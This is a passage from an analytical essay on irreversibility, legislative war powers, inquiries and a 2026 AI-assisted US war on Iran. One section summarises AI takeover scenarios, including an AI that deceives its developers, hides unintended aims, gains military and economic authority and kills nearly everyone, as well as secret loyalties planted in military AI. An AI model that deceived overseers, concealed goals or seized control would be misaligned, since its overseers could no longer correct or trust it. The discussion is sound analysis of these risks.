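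Doing nothing can also be irreversible, which is why a ship's crew cannot wait for better intelligence about an incoming missile. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days, and governments that waited to learn more could not save them afterwards. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, makes the same point about global warming, where delay avoids spending money that cannot be recovered but allows more warming, which may also be irreversible.

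Waiting also has no value unless the information arrives in time. If there is a 50% chance that the intelligence comes within the month, the gain from waiting falls from 30 to 15. If it will take a year, a month's pause gains nothing. The same is true of a pause that ends before journalists or a parliamentary committee can find out what happened. Taking a few hours to check whether the records on a fixed building are out of date may be worth far more than waiting a month for a public debate that takes a year.

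In some wars, waiting may teach a commander very little. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone acted. But an army may learn how strong a position is only by attacking it. In that case, a limited first step, such as a patrol or a strike on an empty runway, might be better than either waiting or a full attack, if it does little permanent harm.

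The size of the quasi-option value is hard to know in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica where quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuations right. The ordinary valuations are even harder to get right in war. The −60 in the example stands for people's lives, and a commander who enters −10 instead will conclude that waiting is worth much less. The arithmetic does not determine whether the commander, parliament or the people being bombed should choose that number.

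### Losing the power to order a reversal

A public that can no longer order a reversal cannot use anything it learns later, so this form of irreversibility is the most serious for democratic feedback, even when it kills nobody. A flash war, by contrast, could kill many people within minutes and still leave the survivors able to replace their government. Three recent arguments describe how AI could take that ability away.

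*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that citizens could lose their influence over the state without a coup or a hostile AI. In its account, states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, and perhaps more because states need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does most of the work and taxes on AI profits fund the government, the state has less reason to do what people want. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their populations.

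Elections might continue under these conditions, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Companies made rich by AI would use their money to resist limits on it. Some remedies could make matters worse. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost their job, people will depend on a state that no longer needs them.

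An automated army would also have no conscripts who could refuse rebel generals' orders, as French conscripts did in 1961. It would obey whoever controlled its software, whether or not that was an elected government.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how people could deliberately use AI to seize power. Anyone seizing power has always needed many others to cooperate, and AI that could replace soldiers and officials would remove that need. A head of state could staff the government with AI systems loyal only to him. A developer could hide a secret loyalty in systems that the armed forces later adopt. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a takeover.

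In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a leading company uses AI to automate its research, and within months its systems far surpass the people supervising them. Evidence that the newest system is deceiving the company leaks to the public. In one of two endings, officials and executives continue despite the evidence because a Chinese rival is close behind, and the AI takes control. It makes itself useful, gains authority over more of the economy and the armed forces, and kills nearly everyone once it no longer needs them.

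| | Speed | Visible warning | Whether institutions obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Slow, with no sudden jump in AI capability | Many small changes, often welcome ones | They keep to their procedures, but voters influence the results less and less |
| *AI-Enabled Coups* | A sudden seizure, perhaps after long preparation | Concentrated control of AI may be visible, but secret loyalties may not be | Human staff could refuse, but the AI replacing them would not |
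| *AI 2027* | Months for the leap in capability, a few years to catastrophe | Real but disputed evidence, which leaks | People follow orders, while the AI only appears to |

None of these has happened. Even the operators of the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 could still shut them down.

The gradual argument depends on AI continuing to improve while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption of such scenarios, and criticises the mechanisms behind two of them. The assumption is open to doubt because companies may struggle to sell their products or keep building data centres if most consumers lose their incomes and public institutions decay. The process could then stall while voters still have some power. But Kulveit and colleagues fear that a richer economy run mostly by machines might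 not need those consumers.

The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, so the source of a state's revenue does not determine how it treats its citizens. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, offices and army. No state has yet been able to do without its people, so there is no good historical test of the argument.

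Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed what was happening, they would struggle to agree to stop, because any company or country that held back would lose ground to its competitors. This argument is persuasive for armies and export industries, but less so for courts and legislatures, where a country could keep people in charge without losing much to its rivals.

A coup of the kind Davidson and his co-authors describe requires AI that can do most of the work of soldiers and officials, and armed forces would have to adopt it widely enough to depend on it. Rival services or companies with comparable systems could resist. Secret loyalties in the AI would also have to go undetected by people testing for them. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them with few people left to control it. They might lose power to it, which would not help the public.

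*AI 2027* depends most on speed. Its scenario requires automated research to accelerate progress dramatically, although experiments still take time and computing power. It also requires an AI to acquire aims its developers did not intend and to hide them well enough to gain authority. *AI 2027* presents this as a possible course of events, and a slower version would give governments more chances to react. In the other ending, the leaders slow down and people keep control of AI, but a small committee still makes the decisive choice before voters can.

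Slower change would not necessarily leave the public in a better position. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. That event might be the first thing most people notice, and by then the institutions they would need to respond would already be weaker. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, no such event has to occur. They list the thresholds beyond which people could not recover their influence as an open research question, so a government could pass one without knowing it.

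They suggest watching for signs such as laws becoming too complex for people to understand and votes having less effect on policy. They also want faster democratic processes, but warn that giving voters more direct power would not be enough if AI shaped what voters believed.

Reversal may also take longer the later it begins, because people stop learning skills they expect machines to take over. Suppose that restoring human control of some public function would take three years if the work began today, plus six months for each year of delay. Suppose too that the public will lose the power to insist on it in 12 years. If the work begins in six years, it takes six years and finishes just in time. If it begins in seven, it takes six and a half years and finishes 18 months too late. The public would therefore have to act within six years, when the system might be working well and few people would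 see a reason to replace it.

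## What speed takes from legislatures and inquiries

A legislature can keep all its legal powers and still lose its influence over a war if the fighting ends before it votes. One person can decide faster than an assembly, which is why constitutions have usually given the executive the job of fighting wars. Faster weapons increase the executive's advantage, although some of that advantage comes from rules that legislatures wrote or failed to enforce.

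### The old case for a fast executive

In *The Federalist 70* (1788), Alexander Hamilton defended the American constitution's single president by arguing that "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" come more easily to one man than to many. He thought these qualities mattered most in war. In a legislature, however, he considered quick decisions "oftener an evil than a benefit", because quarrels between parties encourage deliberation and restrain the majority.

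Hamilton also expected a single executive to be easier to hold to account. When several people share power, each can claim that the others overruled him, and the public cannot tell whom to remove. A single president was supposed to provide both speed and someone to blame, but that works only if people can see that he made the decision.

The political theorist William Scheuerman updated the argument in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004). He holds that the separation of powers rests on assumptions about time: legislatures make general rules for the future, courts judge the past, and executives deal with the present. As technology and economic life speed up, laws go out of date sooner and more problems look like emergencies. Legislatures then pass more decisions to the executive, and can lose power this way even if no one seizes it.

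In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues that nuclear weapons have already ended democratic control over the gravest decision a state can make. A president who can launch them alone needs neither a declaration of war from Congress nor an army of people who might refuse to fight. But only a response to incoming missiles has to come within minutes. A president who wanted to strike first could also launch that quickly, but could instead spend weeks consulting Congress. In her earlier book, *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), Scarry argues that emergencies do leave room for thought, because people can deliberate in advance and rehearse what they have decided, as they do with resuscitation.

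Slowness may even have military value. Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, cites research finding that mature democracies are more likely than not to win their wars against autocracies. One explanation is that governments avoid bad wars when they have to justify them in public. If so, removing the legislature from the decision would save time but also remove a check against bad wars. The finding concerns wars that states had time to choose, though, so it is weak evidence about how to respond to an attack already under way.

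### How quickly a legislature can act

Legislative procedure takes very little time when legislators agree. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised force against those responsible, by 98 votes to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House. Both chambers took up the measure by unanimous consent, which skips the usual steps when no member objects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Resolution* (2023), Congress has typically authorised force faster than the deadlines it set itself in 1973 require, and has never fully used the special procedures it created for the purpose.

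In 2001, Congress authorised the president to use force against the nations, organisations and people he decided were responsible for the September 11 attacks. According to *The Insidious War Powers Status Quo*, presidents have since used that authorisation against groups in Somalia, Syria, Iraq and elsewhere, including some groups that did not exist when Congress passed it. Congress passed it after three days of work, and the executive relied on it for more than two decades, which is roughly the danger Hamilton saw in a quick legislature.

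Taking such an authority back is harder. The law provides no fast procedure for repeal, and opponents in the Senate can typically prolong debate until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Legislators who vote to withdraw troops or cut off their funding also risk looking unpatriotic, which is why Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes sending troops as a "one-way ratchet".

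She adds that legislatures are freer to condemn an operation that ended quickly or put few troops abroad. An automated operation might fit that description well, and members of parliament could then criticise it, but too late to stop it.

### The War Powers Resolution, step by step

Congress tried to solve the ratchet problem in November 1973, when it passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto. The law's main device is a time limit that ends an operation unless Congress approves it. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) sets out how the law applies when the president uses force without a declaration of war or other authorisation.

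| Step | When | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Before forces enter hostilities, "in every possible instance" | The president asks Congress for its views |
| Report | Within 48 hours | The president explains the reasons, the legal authority and the expected scope and duration |
| Vote to authorise | Introduction by day 30; committee reports by days 36 and 46; any compromise text by day 56 | Each chamber votes within three days of receiving the measure from its committee |
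| Limit | Day 60 | The president ends the use of force, unless Congress has authorised it, extended the period or cannot meet because of an attack |
| Extension | Up to day 90 | The president certifies that the safety of the troops requires more time to withdraw them |

The days count from the report, or from when it was due. So if the president reported at the last moment and used the whole extension, an operation could run for 92 days without a vote and stay within the time limits.

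The 48-hour report shortens the feedback delay, at least for Congress. But the first day of strikes on Iran ended with 24 hours still left to submit the report. The president is supposed to consult Congress earlier, though skipping this step has no automatic consequence. The report matters more than the consultation because it starts the 60-day period.

Lawyers disagree about what the 60 days mean. Some read them as permission to fight for two months for any reason. The Congressional Research Service notes that this is hard to reconcile with other parts of the law, under which the president may act only in cases such as an attack on the country or its forces and gains no new authority. On this narrower reading, the 60 days give Congress time to approve fighting the president was not entitled to start. The broader reading has still had political influence. During the war with Iran, the Republican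 senator John Curtis backed the president but said he would not support fighting beyond 60 days without approval, according to CBS News' *Senate rejects 4th attempt to curb Trump's war powers in Iran* (2026).

### What the Supreme Court removed in 1983

The 1973 law also gave Congress a way to end an operation before day 60. The two chambers could order the troops out by passing a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president and so cannot be vetoed. In each chamber, a committee has 15 days and the full chamber then has three to vote, which makes 36 days for the two in turn. If the chambers pass different texts, negotiators get six days to agree and the chambers another six to vote, for a total of 48. The law calls for the "prompt" appointment of negotiators but sets no deadline for it. The Pentagon counted 38 days of strikes on Iran, only two more than the shorter timetable.

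The concurrent resolution lost most of its legal force in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a U.S. Supreme Court case about immigration. Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired, and the government decided not to deport him. A statute allowed either chamber of Congress to cancel such decisions by itself, and the House cancelled this one. The Court struck down that power, holding that an act with the effect of law must pass both chambers and go to the president for signature or veto.

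A concurrent resolution passes both chambers but does not go to the president, so it fails the second half of that test. The Court did not rule on the War Powers Resolution itself. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but thought the reasoning was too broad, and wanted to strike down only vetoes in which Congress had acted like a court. His narrower approach might have preserved the concurrent resolution provision. Congress never removed it from the statute, but few people now expect a president to obey such a resolution.

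Later in 1983, Congress added a substitute, a joint resolution, which does go to the president. In the Senate, the committee has ten days, after which any senator can move to take the measure away from it. Debate is limited to ten hours. The House has no matching fast procedure.

The change in the number of votes matters more than the change in procedure. With every member present, a simple majority is 218 representatives and 51 senators, while overriding a veto takes 290 and 67. A president can therefore continue an unauthorised operation with the support of 34 senators, even if every other member of Congress opposes him. On paper, the 1973 law still requires him to win a majority in both chambers by day 60.

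The Saudi-led campaign in Yemen, which the United States supported, began in March 2015. The Senate passed a resolution to withdraw American forces 45 months later, on 13 December 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2019) records that this was the first time the Senate had passed such a measure under the fast procedure. The House did not act on it before the session ended.

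The next House passed its own version in February 2019, with an added amendment about anti-Semitism. The Senate's procedural adviser reportedly found that the amendment had too little to do with withdrawing troops for the measure to keep its fast-track status. The Senate then had to pass a new text, which the House approved. President Trump vetoed it in April 2019. The Senate's attempt to override the veto won 53 votes, 14 short of the 67 needed, so he could continue the military involvement that majorities in both chambers had voted to end.

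### Libya and the meaning of "hostilities"

The 60-day limit applies only to "hostilities", which the statute does not define. The House committee that wrote the original bill defined the word broadly, to include confrontations in which nobody had yet fired a shot but there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict.

American forces began striking Libya on 19 March 2011, as part of a coalition acting under a UN resolution to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's army. President Obama reported to Congress on 21 March, so the 60 days ended on 20 May. By then NATO had taken command and the United States was mostly refuelling allied aircraft and supplying intelligence, but it was still attacking air defences and firing missiles from drones.

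In June the administration told Congress that none of this amounted to hostilities. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, gave a Senate committee four reasons: the mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, the risk of escalation was low, and the military means were modest. Senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department had reportedly disagreed, but the president adopted this reading.

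Congress left the matter unresolved. On 24 June the House voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation and 238 to 180 against cutting off most of its funding. Ten members sued, but a federal judge dismissed the case in October because they lacked standing. NATO ended the campaign on 31 October, more than seven months after the first strikes.

Koh had reasonable grounds for distinguishing Libya from Vietnam, where more than 58,000 Americans died. But two of his four reasons depend on how much danger Americans face, which automation reduces. A government could apply the same reasoning to a much larger bombing campaign by unmanned aircraft, at least if the enemy could not hit back, even though the people being bombed would notice little difference between that campaign and hostilities.

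Cyber operations fit the 1973 law even less well, since they don't involve sending troops anywhere. Deeks quotes the legal scholar Matthew Waxman, who observes that if war powers exist mainly to protect American lives, cyberattacks "would barely register at all". Congress has partly filled this gap with a separate rule requiring the military to tell the defence committees about certain sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours. Deeks doubts that this is soon enough, because two states with autonomous systems could escalate a good deal in that time.

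### Prior consent in Germany and Britain

A legislature avoids the ratchet if it votes before the operation begins. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the approval of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before it sends armed forces into operations abroad. If danger is imminent, the government may act first, but it must promptly ask for approval and end the operation if the Bundestag refuses.

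The exception left a gap for operations that end before parliament can vote. In February 2011 German military aircraft flew armed soldiers into Libya to evacuate more than a hundred people from an oil site. The operation was over within hours, and the government never asked the Bundestag to approve it. In 2015 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government only had to inform parliament, because a vote after the operation had ended would have changed nothing. That rule is sensible for a rescue in which nobody died, but it depends on how long an operation lasts, regardless of how much damage it does, and a destructive cyberattack can be over sooner than an evacuation.

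The British government can legally deploy the armed forces without Parliament's approval, but in 2011 it acknowledged a convention that the House of Commons should first have a chance to debate, except in an emergency. On 29 August 2013, eight days after a chemical attack near Damascus, the Commons voted by 285 to 272 against military action in Syria. The prime minister, David Cameron, accepted the result. It remains one of the clearest cases of a legislature stopping an operation before it began.

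Theresa May did not ask Parliament for approval in 2018 before British aircraft joined strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites. The strikes took place on 14 April, seven days after another chemical attack and two days before the Commons returned from its Easter break. May cited the need for speed and secrecy. But she had about as many days as Cameron had, and he had recalled Parliament from its summer holiday, so lack of time is not a convincing explanation. Cameron's defeat in the earlier vote gave her an obvious reason to avoid another.

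| Country | Before force is used | Afterwards | Main way around the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Bundestag must approve | Prompt request for approval if danger was imminent | The operation ends before a vote |
| Britain | Commons debate, by convention | No legal requirement | The government declares the matter urgent |
| France | No approval needed for operations short of declared war | Notice within three days, a vote after four months | The operation lasts less than four months |
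| United States | Consultation where possible | Report within 48 hours, limit at 60 days | The government denies that there are hostilities |

Requiring a prior vote is a strong check on a war that a government plans, but every country in the table lets the executive act alone at first when responding to an attack. This exception did limited harm when a response took weeks to organise and the legislature could catch up, but it matters more when the war may begin and end with that first response.

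### Handing the decision to a machine

States may come to think they need automatic responses to hypersonic missiles or fast cyberattacks. Deeks argues that a leader who installs such a system may in effect have delegated the decision to start a war to a machine. In the UVA Law interview *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, she gives the example of a network that responds to an attack on military bases by triggering software already hidden in the attacker's systems, causing physical damage.

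Presidents have delegated such decisions to people before. Dwight Eisenhower gave seven military officials the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and more recent presidents have let the military start some offensive cyber operations without asking them. Deeks's longer article, *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*, lists the drawbacks of delegating. Officers may not act as the president would have, and they tend to be less sensitive to wider foreign policy concerns. Control also moves from civilians to soldiers, and the public may not be able to tell who decided.

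The first legal questions are whether the Constitution allows the president to delegate such a decision at all, and whether Congress may forbid or limit the delegation. If Congress can't, it might still be able to demand a report on every delegation. Presidents have sometimes resisted even modest limits. The article also finds that neither Congress nor the president always knows which delegations are in force.

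The argument that software is not a delegate is persuasive where the condition for acting is simple and sensors can check it. If a president orders a ship's gun to fire at any missile on course to hit the ship, he has made the decision himself, in advance, and the gun applies it. The argument is weaker where the system has to work out whether an attack has happened. The United States has said that whether a cyber operation counts as a use of force depends partly on who carried it out and what they intended. Deeks wrote in 2020 that an autonomous system could hardly judge intent. Software has improved greatly since then, but attackers still route their operations through other people's computers, so a defender may lack evidence of who attacked and why, however well the software reasons.

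Congress has already given one advance authorisation of this kind. A 2018 law lets the military act in foreign cyberspace when the president and the defence secretary determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting a campaign of cyberattacks against the United States. Because the law covers only these four countries, an automated system that cannot identify the attacker cannot rely on it. Deeks notes that a fifth country could imitate one of the four to provoke a response against the country it was imitating.

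A mistaken response would also raise questions of international law. In a brief that Erskine (2025) includes in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Deeks names three likely causes of error: poor training, data that another state deliberately corrupted, and unintended interactions between two automated systems. She thinks the state would probably have broken the law on the use of force unless its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable. An honest mistake is hard to define when no person held the mistaken belief. Courts might instead look at how carefully officials tested the system before switching it on.

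The problem may be less urgent than it sounds, because cyber exchanges between states have seldom escalated, according to some scholars whom Deeks cites. Perhaps this is because an attacker needs to know of a suitable weakness at the right moment. But some of the restraint may come from officials' hesitation, which an automatic system would remove. Hamilton accepted a fast executive because the public would know whom to blame. If an automatic system started a war, the president could blame its designers and they could blame the data, so the public would no longer know who was responsible.

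### What the Iraq Inquiry could still change

An inquiry finds out what happened, but it cannot order anyone to stop, and other institutions decide what to do about its findings. The French commission of 1957 reported while the war in Algeria was still going on, but Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war began only after British combat operations there had ended.

British forces joined the invasion of Iraq on 20 March 2003, two days after the Commons had backed military action by 412 votes to 149. In October 2006 the Commons rejected a motion for an inquiry by 298 to 273. Ministers argued that it would be wrong to hold one while troops were still fighting. Gordon Brown's government opened the Iraq Inquiry in July 2009, 76 months after the invasion, under Sir John Chilcot, a retired civil servant. It reported 83 months later, on 6 July 2016.

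Some of the second delay came from a dispute over publishing Tony Blair's notes to President George W. Bush, and some from the practice of letting people respond to criticism before it is published. Chilcot also had to cover eight years of policy. Lord Butler's narrower review of the intelligence on Iraqi weapons took about five months in 2004. Inquiries can therefore be fairly quick if their question is limited and they get the documents. But Butler reported 16 months after the invasion, and British troops stayed for another five years.

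Chilcot found that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options, that the government had presented the threat from Iraqi weapons with a certainty the intelligence did not justify, and that its planning for the aftermath was wholly inadequate. These findings changed doctrine, and the Ministry of Defence wrote a handbook for planning operations that tells officials to challenge assumptions and ask what happens after the fighting. The findings also damaged reputations, above all Blair's, but he had left office nine years before the report, so voters could not respond by removing him.

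The effect on law was smaller. Inquiries can lead to statutes, and in the 1970s findings on domestic spying by the US Senate's Church Committee helped produce a law on intelligence surveillance. Chilcot's inquiry had no power to decide guilt, and it did not rule on whether the war was legal. In 2017 the High Court in London blocked an attempt to prosecute Blair privately, because English law contained no crime of aggression. The most important change came three years before Chilcot's report. In August 2013 Cameron told the Commons that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and the memory of the war helped to defeat him.

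The report could not help the British service personnel, 179 in all, or the Iraqis who had died in Iraq. The inquiry estimated that at least 150,000 Iraqis, most of them civilians, had died by July 2009.

An inquiry into an automated operation would have some advantages over Chilcot's. Software can record every step it takes, and Deeks suggests that a transparent algorithm might be easier to audit than a person, who can forget or lie. But the logs have to exist and survive, and secrecy can keep them from legislators. Congress needed months to obtain even the classified policy on who may approve offensive cyber operations. Handrinos describes a lecture in which Deeks calls the combination of official secrecy and opaque software a "double black box". Reporters also can't visit the scene of a cyberattack and talk to the soldiers.

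The pace of development also makes it harder to turn an inquiry's findings into doctrine. Much of what Chilcot said about overconfident intelligence and poor planning still applied in 2016, because governments still gathered intelligence and planned wars in much the same way. But a seven-year inquiry into a targeting system would describe software that the armed forces had since replaced several times, and its technical advice might be of little use to operators of the current version.

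## Congress, the voters and the AI-assisted war on Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American staff used AI software to prepare their target lists. Within a week, members of Congress forced votes on stopping the war. But the two chambers did not agree to tell President Trump to end it until 23 June, 115 days after the first strikes, and he ignored them. His party lost the House and the Senate in November, and in early December American ships were still blockading Iranian ports. These dates allow an estimate of how much of the feedback delay came from the speed of the war and how much from other causes.

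### How fast the strikes came

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the American campaign, published running totals of the targets it had struck.

| Time since the first strike | Targets struck so far | Daily average since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| About 100 hours | close to 2,000 | about 320 |
| 13 days (12 March) | about 6,000 | about 450 |
| 29 days (28 March) | more than 11,000 | about 310 |
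| 38 days (6 April) | more than 13,000 | about 220 |

Defense One (2026) took the first figure from military units' statements, and Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC* took the second from CENTCOM. The others come from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) and its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) of 6 April. The averages are approximate because the totals are round numbers, but the first day was clearly more than twice as intense as any later period.

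Earlier air campaigns are a reason to be cautious about crediting AI with this pace. In 1991, the coalition against Iraq attacked about 150 targets in its first 24 hours. In 2003, the Pentagon expected to hit several hundred on the first night of its main air assault on Iraq. The opening day in Iran was larger than both.

Over a whole campaign, the comparison is less clear. The US Air Force counted about 19,900 aimpoints struck in a month in 2003, or about 640 a day, compared with about 340 targets a day in Iran. But about 15,600 of those aimpoints were in support of ground troops. Without them the 2003 figure falls to about 140 a day. So the Iran campaign was either about half as fast as the one in 2003 or more than twice as fast, depending on which strikes one includes. (An aimpoint is the spot a weapon should hit, and one target can contain several, so even this comparison is rough.)

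The campaign also followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets, according to General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (IANS, *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*). Guided weapons are far more common than in 1991, which lets each aircraft hit more targets. Maven was one of several reasons for the pace, and nobody has published data showing how much it contributed.

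The best account of what Maven did comes from unnamed officials who worked on a Pentagon investigation and spoke to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times carried Bloomberg's report as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data. In past conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and check how each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped them do much of that work in several minutes. Maven also gives staff access to language models, but the officials did not say what the models contributed.

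People could still reject a target at several stages. Under US doctrine, a proposed target traditionally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Maven is used between the first intelligence and the later reviews. The officials said the order for an overwhelming first strike had shortened the time for finalising targets. The strike was meant to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which is a serious reason to hit many targets at once. But the United States chose the date of the attack, so no enemy was forcing its staff to finish the lists that quickly.

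### Twenty-one votes

| Date | Days since the first strikes | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 2 | Trump notifies Congress |
| 4 and 5 March | 4 and 5 | The first votes to stop the war fail |
| 7 April | 38 | Ceasefire |
| 30 April | 61 | The Senate rejects a sixth resolution, 47–50 |
| 1 May | 62 | Trump writes that hostilities have "terminated" |
| 10–11 June | 102–103 | American aircraft strike Iran again |
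| 23 June | 115 | A concurrent resolution to end the war clears both chambers |
| 7 July | 129 | Another round of strikes begins |
| 24 September | 208 | The Senate rejects a new resolution, 49–50 |
| 3 November | 248 | Republicans lose both chambers |
| 19 November | 264 | The Senate rejects another resolution, 48–51 |

When the first votes failed, American forces had struck about 2,000 of the 13,000 targets they would hit before the ceasefire. If Congress had ordered a halt that week and the president had obeyed, American forces would not have struck the other 85% or so. Congress therefore voted early enough to make a large difference, but the war's opponents lacked a majority.

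Neither chamber of Congress had voted to stop the war by the ceasefire on 7 April. Trump may have wanted to limit the damage to his party from rising petrol prices, which would count as democratic feedback of a sort, but how much this influenced him is unknown.

The ceasefire made it harder to apply the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit. Trump had notified Congress on 2 March, so the 60 days ended on 1 May. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators on 30 April that a ceasefire "pauses or stops" the clock, according to CBS News' *Senate rejects Democrats' 6th Iran war powers resolution ahead of 60-day deadline*. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, doubted that the statute supported this. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country was "not at war" and that he was reluctant to get ahead of the administration during sensitive negotiations.

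If the 60-day clock had paused on 7 April, Trump would have used 36 days and had 24 left. His letter of 1 May went further by declaring the hostilities over. On that view, any later strikes would presumably start a new 60-day clock. A president could then bomb for eight weeks, stop, and start again without ever reaching the limit.

Less than six weeks after the letter, American aircraft struck Iran again. AP's *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states* (2026) described a second round of strikes lasting into 11 June, after Trump warned that Tehran would "pay the price" for stalled negotiations. Iran responded with attacks on Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan.

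The House approved a concurrent resolution that month, and the Senate adopted it on 23 June. It was the first such measure to pass both chambers, according to CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026). The White House argued that the resolution had no legal force, as administrations of both parties have argued about concurrent resolutions since the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling.

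The Senate majority for the resolution lasted a day. Four Republicans had voted for it, and Trump criticised them the next day at a tense lunch with Republican senators. Several then changed sides and defeated a separate measure, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*. That measure had advanced in May, partly because some Republicans were absent.

The House was more consistent, approving another resolution in July and a third on 15 September, by 220 votes to 204 with seven Republicans in favour, according to Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48*. The Senate took 65 days to vote on the September measure, a period that included the election campaign. The 1973 law normally allows it 18 days, but senators can vote to take longer.

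According to DeCamp's *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* (2026), one Democrat who might have supported the resolution missed the Senate vote of 24 September. Her support would have produced a tie, which Vice President JD Vance could have broken against the measure. In November, a Democrat recovering from a stroke was absent, but his vote would not have changed the result.

Few Republicans opposed the war at any point. No more than four of the party's 53 senators voted for each of the resolutions in June, September and November, and they were not always the same senators. Bill Cassidy supported the June measure about a month after losing his primary, in which Trump had endorsed one of his rivals. He opposed the later two, although he no longer had a renomination to protect. Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran* that Thom Tillis,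 who was retiring, voted for the September resolution and against the November one.

Tillis told CBS News that the November measure was "just a statement from Congress", one he had already made. He preferred to hold Hegseth accountable through the budget. The resolution's doubtful legal force had therefore lost it at least one vote. That doubt could also win votes, since a senator may find it easier to defy a president of his own party when the vote will not bind him.

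Some Republicans opposed the resolutions because they supported the war. Before the November vote, Senator Tim Sheehy said the United States should "finish the job", according to WFTV's *Senate Republicans block latest Democratic effort to end the war in Iran*. Votes alone don't show whether a senator acted out of conviction or loyalty. The June reversal is the best evidence of loyalty, because the senators who changed their votes had learned little new about Iran overnight.

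### What the voters thought

By November, 56.5% of Americans opposed the war and 35.9% supported it, according to a polling average in The Blaze's *Iran conflict was 'crucial' factor in Republican rout* (2026). In surveys of midterm voters, about six in ten called the decision to use force wrong.

These results do not show when people turned against the war, because pollsters asked about the original decision more than eight months after it was made. Some voters may have opposed the war from the first day, and others may have changed their minds when petrol became expensive or when the strikes resumed. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, says there were clear signs beforehand that such a war would be unpopular. The parties disagreed publicly from the first votes. If Berinsky is right that people follow their party's leaders, many voters could have chosen a side within days.

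Americans probably needed much less time to judge this war than the French needed to judge the wars in Indochina and Algeria. The two main parties never both supported the war in Iran for long, and anyone who bought petrol felt the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. A CBS exit poll found that voters worried about affording petrol were more likely to oppose the decision to attack, according to Outlook India's *US Midterms 2026* (2026). Prices may have changed people's minds, or people who already disliked the government may have been more likely to say they were struggling.

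About a quarter of Republicans told the same pollsters that the war was a mistake. The four Republican senators were a much smaller share of their party in the Senate. A Republican senator who supported the war was still voting with most Republicans in his electorate, though against most of the country.

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Vance said "the reason we lost is the war", and Trump called his assessment largely true but said he would have done nothing differently, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran war, Israel ties* (2026). The surveys support a more modest claim:

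| How important was it to your vote? | Crucial (%) |
|---|---|
| Government corruption | 55 |
| Cost of living | 49 |
| War with Iran | 34 |

A further 40% called the war a major factor. ABC and NBC published the same 34%, and AP reported about a third. These figures are probably not independent, because AP and other news organisations had commissioned a joint survey of about 75,000 people before the election and 25,000 at polling places.

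The war also raised the cost of living, so counting the voters who named each issue cannot separate the two. Truthdig's *The Straight of Hormuz Midterms* makes this point and describes how expensive fuel and fertiliser hurt farmers in states that switched to the Democrats. A president's party usually loses seats in midterms. The war very likely made the defeat worse, but none of these surveys shows that the Republicans would have kept either chamber without it.

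Even voters who had made up their minds about the war on its first weekend had to wait 248 days to vote in the congressional election. The new Congress takes office in January, 61 days after the election. The constitutional calendar sets these dates, regardless of how many targets the air force strikes each day.

### What the election had changed by December

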